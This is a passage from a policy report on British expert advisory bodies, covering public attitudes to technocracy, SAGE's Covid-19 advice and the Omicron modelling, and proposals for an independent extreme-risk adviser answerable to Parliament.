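The table gives the size of the three main groups and their average scores (from 1 to 7) across all nine countries. The "party-democratic" group is most at ease with ordinary politics, in which parties compete and the winners govern.

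| Group | All nine countries | Great Britain | Expertise | Anti-politics | Elitism | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 16.3% | 15.8% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Party-democratic | 15.3% | 14.8% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Populist | 14.1% | 11.0% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The populists want expertise as much as the technocrats do. The first study found much the same, and *The technocratic side of populist attitudes*, a Spanish survey, found that the largest group supported both rule by the people and a role for experts. A politician who attacks an expert body in the name of the people may therefore have supporters who want more experts in government, but different ones. Reform's promise to recruit "superforecasters" to the OBR would suit such voters.

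The label "technocratic" can also mislead, because the table does not show that one Briton in six wants experts to rule. The group's score for elitism is 4.1, barely above the middle of the scale, and its score for anti-politics is exactly the average for everyone. Its members stand out for combining a strong wish for expertise with little populism. A person can want evidence-based policy and skilled leaders, and doubt the wisdom of crowds, without wanting to take any decision away from Parliament.

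More than half of the sample belonged to none of the three groups, which suggests that most voters have no settled view of who should govern. Bertsou and colleagues classed 22% as moderate populists, and another 23% were close to the average on almost everything.

The technocratic group also leans left on economics. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher numbers mean more support for free markets, it averaged 2.8, compared with 3.6 for the party-democratic group and 2.3 for the populists. Any British voters who suspect the OBR of enforcing a free-market orthodoxy could easily include the people keenest on expertise.

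### Designing, deciding and carrying out

Asking people to choose between complete arrangements shows more directly who they want to hold power. In a 2017 experiment, 7,357 people in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Romania each saw two ways of making policy on one issue, such as climate change or taxation, and picked the one they preferred. Researchers randomly varied who designed the policy, who took the final decision and who carried it out, so they could compare all the arrangements in which experts did a job with all those in which politicians did it.

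People were 9 percentage points more likely to choose an arrangement if independent experts, rather than the national government, designed the policy. They were also 9 points more likely to choose one if experts, rather than a cross-party committee of MPs, carried out the policy. For the final decision, people were as likely to choose an arrangement that gave it to experts as one that gave it to parliament, and about 5 points more likely to choose one that put it to a referendum.

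The researchers expected people to prefer that elected politicians make the decision, but people had no such preference. This result is evidence against the claim that voters instinctively object to unelected decision-makers. However, people disliked handing the design or the decision to the European Union's institutions, so they do not accept every unelected body.

Climate policy stood out, with experts gaining 18 points for designing it, 18 for carrying it out and 7.5 for taking the decision. On the economy, they gained only 5 points for designing policy. If Britons felt the same way, they would be more willing to give power to the CCC, which a major party wants to abolish, than to the OBR, which all the main parties intend to keep. But the experiment did not include Britain, where climate politics has changed a great deal since 2017.

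The experiment also did not test the arrangement that matters most for the two British bodies, in which experts advise and politicians decide. Vittori (2024) knew of no earlier study in which citizens, experts and politicians could each be given either the final decision or only an advisory role, and planned one.

### Agreeing with the experts

Voters may judge an expert body by what it is likely to recommend. *Parliament, people or technocrats* (Beiser-McGrath 2021) starts from a "spatial" model, in which each person's preferred policy is a point on a line. In this model, people compare that point with current policy, what experts recommend and what the public as a whole would choose, and they want power to go to whoever is closest. The effect should be stronger on issues they care about.

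In an invented example, a tax on flights is £20 a ticket, experts recommend £70, and the average citizen would choose £40. A voter who wants £80 is closest to the experts, so she wants them to decide. A voter who wants £40 would prefer a referendum, and one who is happy with £20 would leave the decision to parliament. All three could have reached these views just by working out who would set the tax closest to what they want, even though they may talk about democracy and expertise.

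Survey experiments in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the argument, which offers another explanation for the climate results of 2017. People may have thought climate policy too technical for politicians, or they may have wanted faster action and expected experts to recommend it. In the second case, support for experts would fall if they recommended slower action or if voters changed their minds about the goal.

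### Do voters or parties start the hostility?

The same model shows how a party could turn its supporters against an adviser without mentioning the adviser. If the party persuades them that net zero is too expensive, the CCC's recommendations will be far from what they want.

Political scientists call the signal voters take from their own side a party cue. Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003) showed how strong these cues can be. Cohen asked American students to judge a welfare programme that was either very generous or very strict. Without party information, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the programme, they mostly followed their party, even if that meant liberals backing harsh cuts. They also tended to deny that the party's view had influenced them.

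John Bullock found a limit to this in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011). When people received a good description of a policy, its content affected their opinions at least as much as the party cue did. Both studies were American, but they suggest that parties have the most influence over subjects that voters know little about, such as the statutory duties of a forecasting office.

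The British split over climate seems to have begun with politicians, who were much more deeply divided than the public, according to the researcher who spoke to the BBC.

Distrust of economists is harder to blame on today's parties. YouGov compared people who voted for Reform in 2024 with people who voted in 2015 for the UK Independence Party (UKIP), then the main anti-EU party. Trust in economists was four points higher among the Reform voters, which is within the margin of error, while among Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat voters it rose by 11 to 18 points. So the distrust was already there in 2017, before Reform existed and before Nigel Farage suggested abolishing the OBR. Leave voters are also 10 points less likely than Remain voters to trust weather forecasters and 7 points less likely to trust sports commentators, though no party has campaigned against either group.

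Even so, the first survey came a year after a referendum in which politicians had spent months attacking economists, so it cannot show what voters thought before they heard those attacks. Changes in party support could also affect the results. If Conservatives who distrusted experts left for Reform, average trust among Conservatives would rise without anybody changing their mind. Tracking the same people's votes and opinions for several years would distinguish changes of opinion from changes of party.

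Most likely, some voters have a general distrust of experts that no recent party created, and parties choose which body to direct it at. That would explain why Reform could threaten the OBR in January 2026 and drop the threat in February, far too soon for its voters' beliefs to have changed.

### Popularity, survival and legitimacy

Public support helps an advisory body survive because it makes closing the body politically harder. Canada's budget officer outlasted a hostile government partly because people knew who he was, whereas the Office of Technology Assessment had admirers in both parties but little public support when it was closed. For a body like the CCC, the share of people with no opinion may therefore matter as much as the share in favour, because people with no opinion will not protest if it closes and are the most likely to adopt a party's view.

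An expert body's legitimacy is a separate matter from its popularity. In the invented town with the sea wall, the engineers presented their own judgement about risk as though the evidence required it. If everyone in the town had admired them, the judgement would still have been hidden, and ministers would have found it even harder to overrule. An unpopular committee that publishes its assumptions and leaves the choice to ministers takes no power away from voters. Parliament is still entitled to abolish it if a majority wants that, but the vote would not show that the committee had exceeded its role.

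## Scientific advice in the Covid-19 pandemic as a test for risk advisers

The OBR and the CCC advise on problems that build up over years. In the Covid-19 pandemic, British ministers had days to decide whether to close schools and forbid people to meet. This urgency makes the pandemic the closest recent case of experts advising a government on a catastrophe. Most of the scientific advice came through the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Some critics later said that SAGE's scientists had too much power, and others said that ministers had used the scientists to avoid blame for their own decisions.

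### How SAGE worked

SAGE meets only in emergencies. The government's chief scientific adviser, a civil servant, calls it together and picks experts who suit the problem. Patrick Vallance held the first meeting on Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, and chaired SAGE with Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England. Baroness Hallett, a former judge, leads the public inquiry into the pandemic. Her report on political decisions, known as Module 2 (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*), records 105 meetings by February 2022 and more than 350 scientists who contributed. Most of them were academics who did the work unpaid, on top of their jobs.

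At first SAGE received its questions mainly from the officials who served COBR, the government's emergency committee, and from May 2020 it received them from a Covid-19 taskforce in the Cabinet Office. Specialist sub-groups did much of the work, including the modelling group SPI-M-O, whose members also brought analyses that nobody had requested. Some of the officials' questions were too vague to answer, and others required more detailed answers than the evidence could support.

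Ministers did not make clear to the scientists what they were trying to achieve. John Edmunds, one of the modellers, told the inquiry that his group was slow to model a lockdown in detail in early March 2020 because he did not know whether such measures were politically acceptable. Because the experts were guessing what politicians would tolerate, ministers learned less about an option they soon adopted. This differs from critics' usual worry that experts narrow what politicians can choose.

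SAGE gave its official advice as minutes that set out a consensus. An official review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended a single, rounded statement, and Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, gave the inquiry a good reason for it. He said that a prime minister given several conflicting opinions will ask which to believe, and will then be relying on one person. But the minutes left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on SPI-M-O, thought this gave ministers too few options and steered them towards a particular course of action.

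The economic effects of the disease, and of restrictions, lay outside SAGE's brief. The Treasury was supposed to cover them.

The public could read little of SAGE's advice in the first months of the pandemic. By custom, the government published SAGE's minutes only after an emergency had ended. It released a first batch of papers on 20 March 2020, three days before the prime minister announced the first lockdown, but held back the names of participants until 4 May and the minutes until 29 May. David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which worked publicly. From the end of May, the government normally published SAGE's papers and minutes within two weeks of each meeting.

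### "Following the science"

UK ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. They probably meant to reassure people that they were listening to the evidence. But evidence alone cannot show whether to close schools. Ministers also had to make a value judgement about how to weigh children's education against the lives that closing schools might save. The phrase also implied that scientists all agreed and that their advice would not change.

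Whitty told the inquiry that the phrase was potentially misleading, and Vallance said it "elided the advice with the policy". Boris Johnson, the prime minister, said he had seen the slogan's limits after talking to Whitty on 28 February 2020, but his government kept using it for weeks. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, thought politicians had used it as a shield for unpalatable decisions. The slogan is a clear example of discursive depoliticisation, since it presented a choice as if there were only one answer.

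Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, defended the phrase by saying that scientists offered advice and politicians considered it and then decided. That may be accurate, but people watching at home could not see this process. They saw ministers standing beside scientists, with nobody to speak for the economic evidence. After May 2020 they could read SAGE's minutes but not the Treasury's advice, which made science look like the only consideration. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, put it better in April 2020 when she said that the science would never be exact and that her government would also have to make careful judgements.

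The slogan also left nobody clearly responsible for mistakes. According to the BBC, senior advisers admitted they had underestimated how fast the virus was spreading. Vallance said they had been wrong to think measures short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave. A minister who had followed that advice could blame the scientists, whom voters could not remove.

Some people blamed the scientists in person. Two men assaulted Whitty in a London park in June 2021, and he needed police protection for nine months. Van-Tam said someone had threatened to cut his family's throats. Hallett thinks the slogan may have contributed to such abuse by implying that scientists had dictated policy, though nobody can show how much.

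### Sunak's complaint

Rishi Sunak, who was chancellor for most of the pandemic, told the Spectator in August 2022 that "we shouldn't have empowered the scientists in the way we did". He was then competing with Liz Truss for the Conservative leadership. He said SAGE's minutes hid disagreement, which he knew about only because a Treasury official had listened to the meetings. He also said the government had refused to discuss the costs of lockdown openly. Graham Medley, who had co-chaired SPI-M-O, replied that the government held the power, so Sunak was really criticising his own colleagues.

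Sunak was right about the minutes, but officials attended SAGE as observers so that they could report the debate to their departments. Ministers could also get other opinions. In September 2020 Johnson met scientists who disagreed with the mainstream advice, along with Anders Tegnell, the epidemiologist behind Sweden's lighter restrictions.

Sunak's complaint about costs also applies to his own department. The Treasury's chief economic adviser told the inquiry that it had no estimate of the jobs or output that would be lost with a lockdown or without one. In a September 2020 briefing on a proposed short lockdown, officials advised Sunak to "push back strongly" and called the economic effects "catastrophic", but did not analyse the effects of letting infections rise. The next month Johnson was still writing notes asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis". Officials had discussed an economic version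 of SAGE in June, but dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury could do the job, a confidence Hallett calls misplaced.

The economic cost of a lockdown was hard for the Treasury to estimate. Many people stay at home when a dangerous virus is spreading, whether or not the law requires it, so the cost is not simply the difference between an open economy and a closed one. But the epidemiologists also had to guess how people would behave, and they still published ranges of estimates. They were influential partly because nobody else had produced comparable estimates, and taking power away from them would not have changed that.

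The complaints that scientists had too much power and that ministers hid behind them can both be true. A minister who has told the country for weeks that she is following the science will find it hard to reject the next piece of advice, even if she adopted the slogan only to protect herself.

### The Omicron scenarios

Critics of SAGE complained most often about its worst-case scenarios. A "reasonable worst-case scenario" describes the worst that could realistically happen if nobody took countermeasures. In autumn 2020 the government used draft scenarios of this kind to help justify a second lockdown, and newspapers attacked the modellers when events turned out differently. The same argument broke out a year later over the new Omicron variant.

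By mid-December 2021 Omicron infections in England were doubling about every two days, fast enough to turn 1,000 infections into 128,000 in a fortnight. The government had just introduced "Plan B", which included working from home and wearing masks in most indoor public places. Two academic groups modelled what might happen under Plan B alone, and under restrictions like "Step 1" and "Step 2" of the previous spring. Step 2 had limited pubs to serving customers outdoors and banned households from meeting inside. The stricter Step 1 had also closed most shops. The table gives the ranges for England in SPI-M-O's *Consensus statement on COVID-19, 15 December 2021* (2021), and what followed.

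| Measures | Peak hospital admissions per day | Peak deaths per day |
|---|---|---|
| Plan B only | 3,000–10,000 | 600–6,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 2 | 3,000–7,000 | 500–3,000 |
| Equivalent to Step 1, while in force | 1,500–5,000 | 200–2,000 |
| What happened, with Plan B only | Just over 2,000 | 215 on 16 January |

SPI-M-O wrote beside its figures that they were "not forecasts or predictions", and SAGE discussed them the next day. SAGE's minutes, *Ninety-ninth SAGE meeting on COVID-19, 16 December 2021* (2021), gave conditional advice that ministers would need tighter measures very soon if the aim was to keep admissions below these levels. SAGE added that ministers would have to consider factors beyond science. Some of this caution was lost in a government paper that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) has published. The paper states that sticking to Plan B "would mean" a peak of 600 to 6,000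 deaths a day, although it also lists the uncertain assumptions.

The cabinet met on 20 December and imposed no further restrictions in England. Simmons, who compared the models with the outcome in an article for the Spectator, reported that admissions then peaked at a little over 2,000 a day. That was below the whole range projected for Plan B, and within the range projected for a set of restrictions that England never introduced.

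A forecast is a claim about what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen if certain assumptions held. A couple who calculate how long their savings would last if they both lost their jobs are not predicting that they will lose them. To show that the calculation was wrong, someone would have to find a mistake in it or, if both did lose their jobs, see whether the money lasted as long as they had calculated.

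At least one important assumption about Omicron failed. According to SPI-M-O's *Statement on COVID-19, 19 December 2021* (2021), neither group tried to predict how people would change their behaviour as they saw the risk grow. Fuller data later showed that people had become much more cautious during December. Omicron was also milder than the earlier Delta variant, but that does not explain the whole gap. When modellers at the University of Warwick assumed that Omicron was half as severe as Delta, about what health officials later estimated, their model still gave a peak of around 14,000 admissions. Their closest version relied on an assumption nobody believed, that Omicron was only a tenth as severe.

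SPI-M-O also made some real forecasts in its statement of 15 December, and they did well. It considered it "highly likely" (a probability of 80–90% on its scale) that admissions would reach 1,000 to 2,000 a day by the end of the year, and they were close to 2,000. It also considered it "almost certain" that infections would far exceed the previous January's peak. Independent SAGE noted that one person in 15 in England had the virus in the last week of 2021.

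A set of correctly labelled scenarios can still mislead a minister if none of them resembles what is about to happen. In *Mr Javid’s arguments for greater lockdown*, the Conservative MP Redwood complained that the modellers had left out better outcomes. He was mostly wrong about severity, because the Warwick group had tested much milder scenarios by 19 December, but he had a point about behaviour. By leaving out a scenario in which people protect themselves, the modellers decided for the minister which mistake would be worse, which is the problem of inductive risk again.

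Officials' requests may partly explain why the modellers left out voluntary changes in behaviour. Medley said at the time that modellers generally model what officials ask them to. Slides from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine are headed "Requested control measures". For the next round of modelling, *Warwick Omicron Modelling* (Dyson and Keeling, 2021) compared Plan B with all or half of the Step 2 restrictions, starting on 28 December or 1 January and ending on one of three dates. These options are all things a government might do, and an official listing them would not think to ask what the public might do without being told.

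SPI-M-O also declined to say which scenarios were most likely, because too much about Omicron was unknown. That was honest, but it left ministers with a tenfold range for deaths and no probabilities. SPI-M-O advised them to rely less on the exact numbers than on comparisons between options. For example, a later modelling statement on the UK Government website estimated that Step 2 restrictions from 28 December to 28 March would reduce deaths by 39%, with a range of 24–54%. A minister can weigh that reduction against three months in which pubs serve only outdoors and households cannot meet inside, but only if someone has estimated the harm those restrictions would do. The Spectator Australia asked that month who was estimating that harm.

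The modellers corrected themselves quickly. On 5 January, the University of Warwick (2022) group marked in grey the model runs that new hospital data had ruled out, including one that peaked at over 10,000 admissions.

Ministers heard a stark warning from their scientists and chose a different course, which they could not have done if the scientists had been in charge. The good outcome does not prove that the cabinet decided well, since ministers knew no more than SAGE did about how severe Omicron would be.

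### The inquiry's findings and the government's reply

Hallett concluded that SAGE worked well and needed no fundamental change. On balance she supported the consensus approach, though she wants future minutes to state the group's confidence, explain the causes of uncertainty and offer ministers a range of options. She found that "following the science" had obscured ministers' responsibility, and suggested "informed by the science" as an improvement. She criticised the politicians most harshly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarises the response of all four British governments as often "too little, too late", and says lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what those governments did and failed to do.

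These findings support Sunak's critics more than Sunak, but Hallett agrees with him that ministers lacked proper economic analysis and that the minutes hid dissent. Her evidence on SAGE came largely from people who had served on it or worked with it, but several of them criticised their own performance.

Hallett recommended that governments publish technical advice, including economic and social advice, as early as possible in an emergency, unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security. She also asked for a register of experts open to new applicants, and for terms of appointment that cover pay and personal security.

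The UK Government (2026) replied in March that it broadly agreed. Its science office already keeps a register, will explore open calls for experts, and will review their terms by 2027. On publication it promised less. SAGE's papers will come out "as and when appropriate", and the government of the day may weigh the risks of publishing against factors that include "public opinion". In answering this recommendation it made no specific commitment on economic advice. Ministers do sometimes have good reason to delay, for instance if half-finished advice might start a panic. But a minister could use "public opinion" to withhold any advice that voters might quote against her. (The government had earlier declined to create the independent statutory body for emergency preparedness that Hallett proposed, as Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry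 report*, reported.)

### Replacing the advisers

The US health secretary attacked the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, a body of scientific advisers, by replacing its members. The committee recommends who should receive which vaccines. If the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, adopts a recommendation, most health insurers must pay for the vaccine, so the committee's advice carries unusual weight.

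On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. He said they had conflicts of interest and that replacing them all would restore public trust. Two days later he named eight replacements, several of whom had criticised vaccines or the response to Covid-19. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending that all babies receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The next month the CDC cut the list of vaccines it recommends for every child, without a committee vote. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended most of Kennedy's appointments and the votes the new members had taken.

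Kennedy's supporters can argue that an elected president's health secretary should be free to choose his own advisers. New governments do appoint new people, usually as terms expire, and a body whose members never change could be accused of orthodoxy. But Kennedy could have kept the old committee and had the CDC publicly reject its advice and give reasons. By replacing everyone at once, he got different advice that still carried the committee's name and its effect on insurers, both of which he would have lost by closing it. Doctors' organisations and several states began to issue their own recommendations, so parents had to decide which experts to believe.

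The Treasury Committee's veto over dismissals would make it difficult for a hostile government to replace the OBR's members. SAGE has no permanent members for such a veto to protect, so the government would only need a chief scientific adviser who invited different people.

### Lessons for other advisers

SAGE's narrow brief was reasonable, since epidemiologists have no special knowledge of unemployment. The mistake was that nobody of similar standing published evidence on the other harms. Hallett wants the government to develop a model that combines health and economic effects, but the Treasury's chief economic adviser thought such a model unworkable. A separate panel of economists would be easier to set up, and would leave ministers to weigh the evidence in public.

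Publishing advice early lets outsiders check it, but the Omicron dispute suggests that governments should also publish the questions they put to advisers. Readers could then have seen whether the modellers had left out the milder outcomes or officials had never asked for them. Putting the assumptions next to the results would also help. SPI-M-O published a detailed table of assumptions on 23 December, three days after the cabinet met.

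Advisers have good reason to explain evidence in public, because people trust them. That trust also makes them useful to a minister who wants to avoid an argument. Separate briefings would help, with scientists answering questions about the evidence and ministers answering for the decision. If a minister must appear alongside a scientist, an economist should be there too.

Some features of the case will not apply to an adviser on extreme risks. SAGE started work when the danger was already visible, whereas an adviser on rare catastrophes must persuade ministers to spend money preparing for something that may never happen. Pandemic modellers could also compare their projections with hospital data within weeks. Someone who estimates the chance of an engineered pandemic this century may never learn whether the estimate was any good, and critics will find it just as hard to show that it was wrong.

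In March 2020 the advisers thought they had more time than they did, so it would also be a mistake to conclude from Omicron that advisers exaggerate. People remember the Omicron scenarios because they were so far from what happened.

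## How an extreme-risk adviser could stay out of party conflict

An extreme risk is a hazard of low or unknown probability that would be a national or global catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a solar storm that disables the electricity grid. Britain has no independent public body to advise on such risks as a whole. Two inquiries have recommended one, but governments of both main parties have put off the decision.

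### The proposals and the replies

The first proposal came from a House of Lords committee that began work during the Covid-19 pandemic. Its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), called for an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit the country's readiness and assess how well it could cope with a disaster. A standing council of experts would challenge the office's work. The committee also wanted the government to base a spending target on the capabilities that the office thought necessary, which would have given the office's advice some influence over spending.

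Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Conservative cabinet minister, told the peers that a minister for resilience would not be enough, because no such minister would ever have the rank to make a chancellor spend money on a potential problem instead of a current one.

Boris Johnson's government agreed with the principle but, in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), postponed a decision on the office until after the Covid-19 inquiry. It also warned that a new body might weaken the accountability of the people who manage each risk. The warning has some merit, because a health secretary whose stockpile ran out could cite a clean audit in their defence. But the National Audit Office has examined departments' spending for decades without taking over responsibility for it.

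Some peers had the CCC in mind as a model. In the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one asked whether ministers had considered a similar structure, which could help Parliament examine the government's promised annual statement on resilience.

In July 2024, Baroness Hallett's UK Covid-19 Inquiry proposed a statutory body to advise all four UK governments on emergencies that affect the whole of society, assess how ready they were and recommend what capacity they needed. In her statement on the inquiry's *Module 1 Report*, she called this her most important recommendation. She asked for a temporary version within 12 months, so that it could start before Parliament legislated.

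Labour ministers replied in January 2025 that independent advice was essential, and that they would take more time to decide how to get it. The UK Government promised eight standing groups of experts, each with an independent chair, to challenge its risk assessments. In *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report from July, ministers also promised independent panels to scrutinise preparations for the most serious emergencies. They had piloted the idea in December 2025.

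The panels are an improvement, but the Cabinet Office convenes them and could stop doing so without asking Parliament. As a peer pointed out in the House of Lords' *Government Resilience Action Plan* debate, ministers have also kept the "lead government department" model, which Hallett wanted to abolish for the largest emergencies. Under this model, the department that deals with a subject every day also rates the risk of an emergency in it. The officials who rate a risk may therefore work for the minister who would have to pay to reduce it. A witness to a UK parliamentary committee wanted someone outside the department to oversee its risk work, and independent experts who answer to Parliament to scrutinise both the department and the overseer.

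In July 2026, a peer renewed the call for an arm's-length body, asking in the House of Lords' *Defence Readiness Bill* debate for one "a bit like the Climate Change Committee" to assess the government's work. Another Lords committee's main recommendations that November, listed in UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), begin with a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, supported by a Chief Resilience Officer. The Cabinet Office said it would review them, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises*.

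A Cabinet minister might overcome part of Letwin's objection, and voters could remove her. But she would be judging her own work, so she could not replace an independent adviser.

### How extreme risks differ from budgets and climate

When a disaster is prevented, the public sees no result. The statistician Sir David Spiegelhalter and his colleague Alexandra Freeman told the House of Lords committee that governments have little incentive to prepare for a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office, and that the public may consider the preparation a waste.

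Events will seldom prove an extreme-risk adviser right. If a pandemic has a 1% chance of starting in any year, the chance of avoiding one for 20 years is about 82%. A prevention programme that halves the yearly risk raises that chance to about 90%. Because 20 years without a pandemic is the most likely outcome with or without the programme, it is very weak evidence that the programme worked. The Office for Budget Responsibility can at least compare its forecasts with actual government borrowing.

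Experts also disagree about how likely these events are, because there are few past cases to count. The government was badly wrong in 2017, when it projected 100 deaths from a new infectious disease while planning for a much more serious influenza pandemic. Politicians can quote that figure either to dismiss an adviser's estimate or to argue for more spending.

Some of the evidence is secret. The government assesses the worst threats in the classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version called the National Risk Register. Some agencies that help check the classified document lacked the clearance to read all of it. The Lords committee saw one version of the assessment and concluded that much of it could safely be public. Critics who suspect an adviser of exaggerating cannot check secret evidence, nor can the adviser use it to answer them. Publishing the evidence on natural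 hazards and accidents would reduce the problem. For hostile threats, senior MPs from several parties could read the evidence in private, as members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee already do with secret material.

Taxpayers would pay for prevention now, but the benefits might come decades later or never. The Treasury's appraisal rules also discount future benefits. The standard rate when the peers reported was 3.5% a year, at which £100 of damage avoided in 30 years counts as about £36 today. Letwin thought this method unsuited to rare catastrophes. The peers cited research finding that reducing disaster risk saves about four times its cost on average, but an average across many kinds of disaster is a poor guide to whether one programme against one rare event is worth funding.

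These features make an extreme-risk adviser easier to attack than the OBR or the CCC. But it has a great advantage, which is that few parties have a fixed position on most of the hazards, such as solar storms. Conservative and Labour ministers gave similar, cautious replies to the two inquiries, which suggests that the delay owes more to governments' dislike of outside scrutiny than to ideology.

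That advantage may not last. The CCC also began with the support of every main party. Arguments over lockdown have already made pandemics more contentious, and other hazards could become so once preventing them means restricting a particular industry.

### What the adviser should work out and what the minister should decide

An invented example shows where an adviser's job should stop. Experts in one country estimate that a pandemic severe enough to kill 500,000 people has a 0.1% to 1% chance of occurring each year. A programme of disease surveillance and laboratory safety would cost £1 billion a year and halve that chance.

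At a probability of 0.1%, the expected number of deaths is 500 a year (500,000 × 0.001). This is an average over a very long period, since in nearly every year the pandemic would kill nobody. Halving the probability prevents 250 expected deaths a year, at a cost of £4 million each. The table shows the same calculation for higher probabilities.

| Yearly probability of the pandemic | Expected deaths a year without the programme | Expected deaths prevented a year | Cost of preventing each death |
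|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 250 | £4 million |
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 500 | £2 million |
| 0.5% | 2,500 | 1,250 | £0.8 million |
| 1% | 5,000 | 2,500 | £0.4 million |

British officials compare such costs with an official value of preventing a death. The Department for Transport's figure for road safety is roughly £2 million, based on surveys of what people would pay to be slightly safer. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent one expected death.

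At that value, the programme is worth its cost only if the yearly probability is above 0.2%. The experts' range extends both above and below 0.2%, so the evidence is not enough to decide whether to buy the programme.

The adviser should supply the probability range, the likely death toll and the programme's cost and effect, and warn the minister how much the result depends on each number. For example, if the programme cut the probability by only a tenth, preventing each death would cost between £2 million and £20 million, and the programme would just break even at the top of the probability range. The adviser could also estimate the economic damage the programme would avoid, which the table leaves out.

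The minister should decide what preventing a death is worth. She may think that losing 500,000 people in one year is much worse than losing them gradually over a century, because so many deaths at once might stop hospitals and even the government from working. If she values preventing each death in such a disaster at £4 million, the programme is worth buying even at the lowest probability. She must also decide how cautious to be when the experts are unsure, and whether £1 billion would do more good in cancer care.

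By publishing only a single "best estimate", the adviser could make the decision for her without anybody noticing. With an estimate of 0.15%, preventing a death costs about £2.7 million and the programme fails the official test, while with 0.3% it costs about £1.3 million and the programme passes. Both estimates are within the range, and a cautious expert could defend either.

### Options instead of recommendations

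In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. compares expert advice to helping a visitor find somewhere to eat. An advocate recommends one restaurant, while an "honest broker" hands over a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose. An extreme-risk adviser who followed Pielke would present the £1 billion programme alongside a cheaper one, a more ambitious one and the option of doing nothing more, with the costs and likely effects of each.

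The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates what bills would cost, is the best-known example of an official body that refuses to recommend policies. Douglas Elmendorf, its former director, told the Treasury Committee that when congressional leaders asked him whether they could do something, he would reply that it was up to them. The CBO works for both the majority and the minority in Congress, so both parties have a use for it.

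The CBO does not make policy recommendations, but politicians have still attacked it. In 2017 it estimated that a Republican health bill would increase the number of people without insurance by more than 20 million. Some House Republicans then proposed abolishing the division that estimates the cost of bills. The House rejected the idea by 309 votes to 116, with many Republicans voting to keep the division. Congress needs a cost estimate for almost every bill that its committees approve, so members would have noticed the loss within days.

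Like the CBO, the Office of Technology Assessment made no recommendations, but it lacked the CBO's protection because few members of Congress depended on its reports for their ordinary work. An extreme-risk adviser would need a regular job like the CBO's. For example, it could publish its own assessment on the same day as the UK government's annual resilience statement to Parliament, which began in 2023, so that MPs could compare it with the minister's account.

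The weakness of Pielke's approach is that whoever writes the guide can steer the choice. Advisers who list one useless option, one ruinous option and one sensible option have in effect recommended the sensible one. Letting MPs from each party add options would help. The list would be longer and would contain some bad ideas, but a party could no longer complain that the experts had ignored its preferred policy.

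### Letting Parliament decide how much risk to accept

Companies often agree on a "risk appetite", the amount of risk they will accept in pursuit of their aims. Adam Marshall, who used to run the British Chambers of Commerce, told the House of Lords committee that governments tend to talk about eliminating risk instead. Sir Mark Walport, a former chief scientific adviser, said one reason is that people blame regulators for failing to stop something harmful, but not for stopping something that would have done good.

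Parliament could vote on a tolerable level of risk and leave the adviser to work out whether the country meets it. The Netherlands does this for floods. Under Dutch law since 2017, by 2050 nobody living behind the main flood defences should face more than a one-in-100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood. Engineers then calculate how strong each stretch of dike must be. Dutch voters who want more safety or lower taxes therefore need to persuade politicians rather than engineers.

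This is harder for pandemics. Suppose MPs decided to tolerate a yearly probability of 0.2% for the pandemic in the example. With estimates from 0.1% to 1%, nobody could tell whether the country met the standard. The adviser would have to choose how much evidence to demand, so experts would again be making the value judgement that MPs thought they had made. MPs could avoid this by voting on something measurable, such as how quickly the country should be able to vaccinate everyone. That target would not be directly linked to the risk, but anyone could check whether the country met it.

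Few MPs would want to vote for a tolerable number of deaths, and their opponents would quote the vote after any disaster. MPs might hurry the vote through, as they did with the sixth carbon budget. Publishing the costs of a stricter and a looser standard beforehand would at least give them specific alternatives to debate.

#### Asking a citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly could consider the question first. Organisers choose ordinary people by lottery to roughly match the population, and the members hear and discuss evidence before voting on recommendations. An assembly could judge whether 500,000 deaths at once are worse than the same number spread over a century, though it would have little to contribute on the probability of a pandemic. Parties might find its judgement harder to dismiss than one from experts.

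Six Commons committees commissioned Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people in 2020 to discuss net zero. Its members supported higher taxes for people who fly often, but ministers did not introduce them. Charities, including one that funds campaigns for climate action, paid for most of the assembly, so a hostile party had an easy way to attack it. Parliament should pay the whole cost of any assembly on extreme risks.

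Like expert advisers, members of a citizens' assembly are unelected, and voters cannot remove them. Cristina Lafont, who opposes "blind deference" to experts, also objects to letting randomly chosen citizens decide for everyone else. An assembly that only advises MPs avoids most of this objection, but MPs can then ignore its advice.

### Assessing every party's plans

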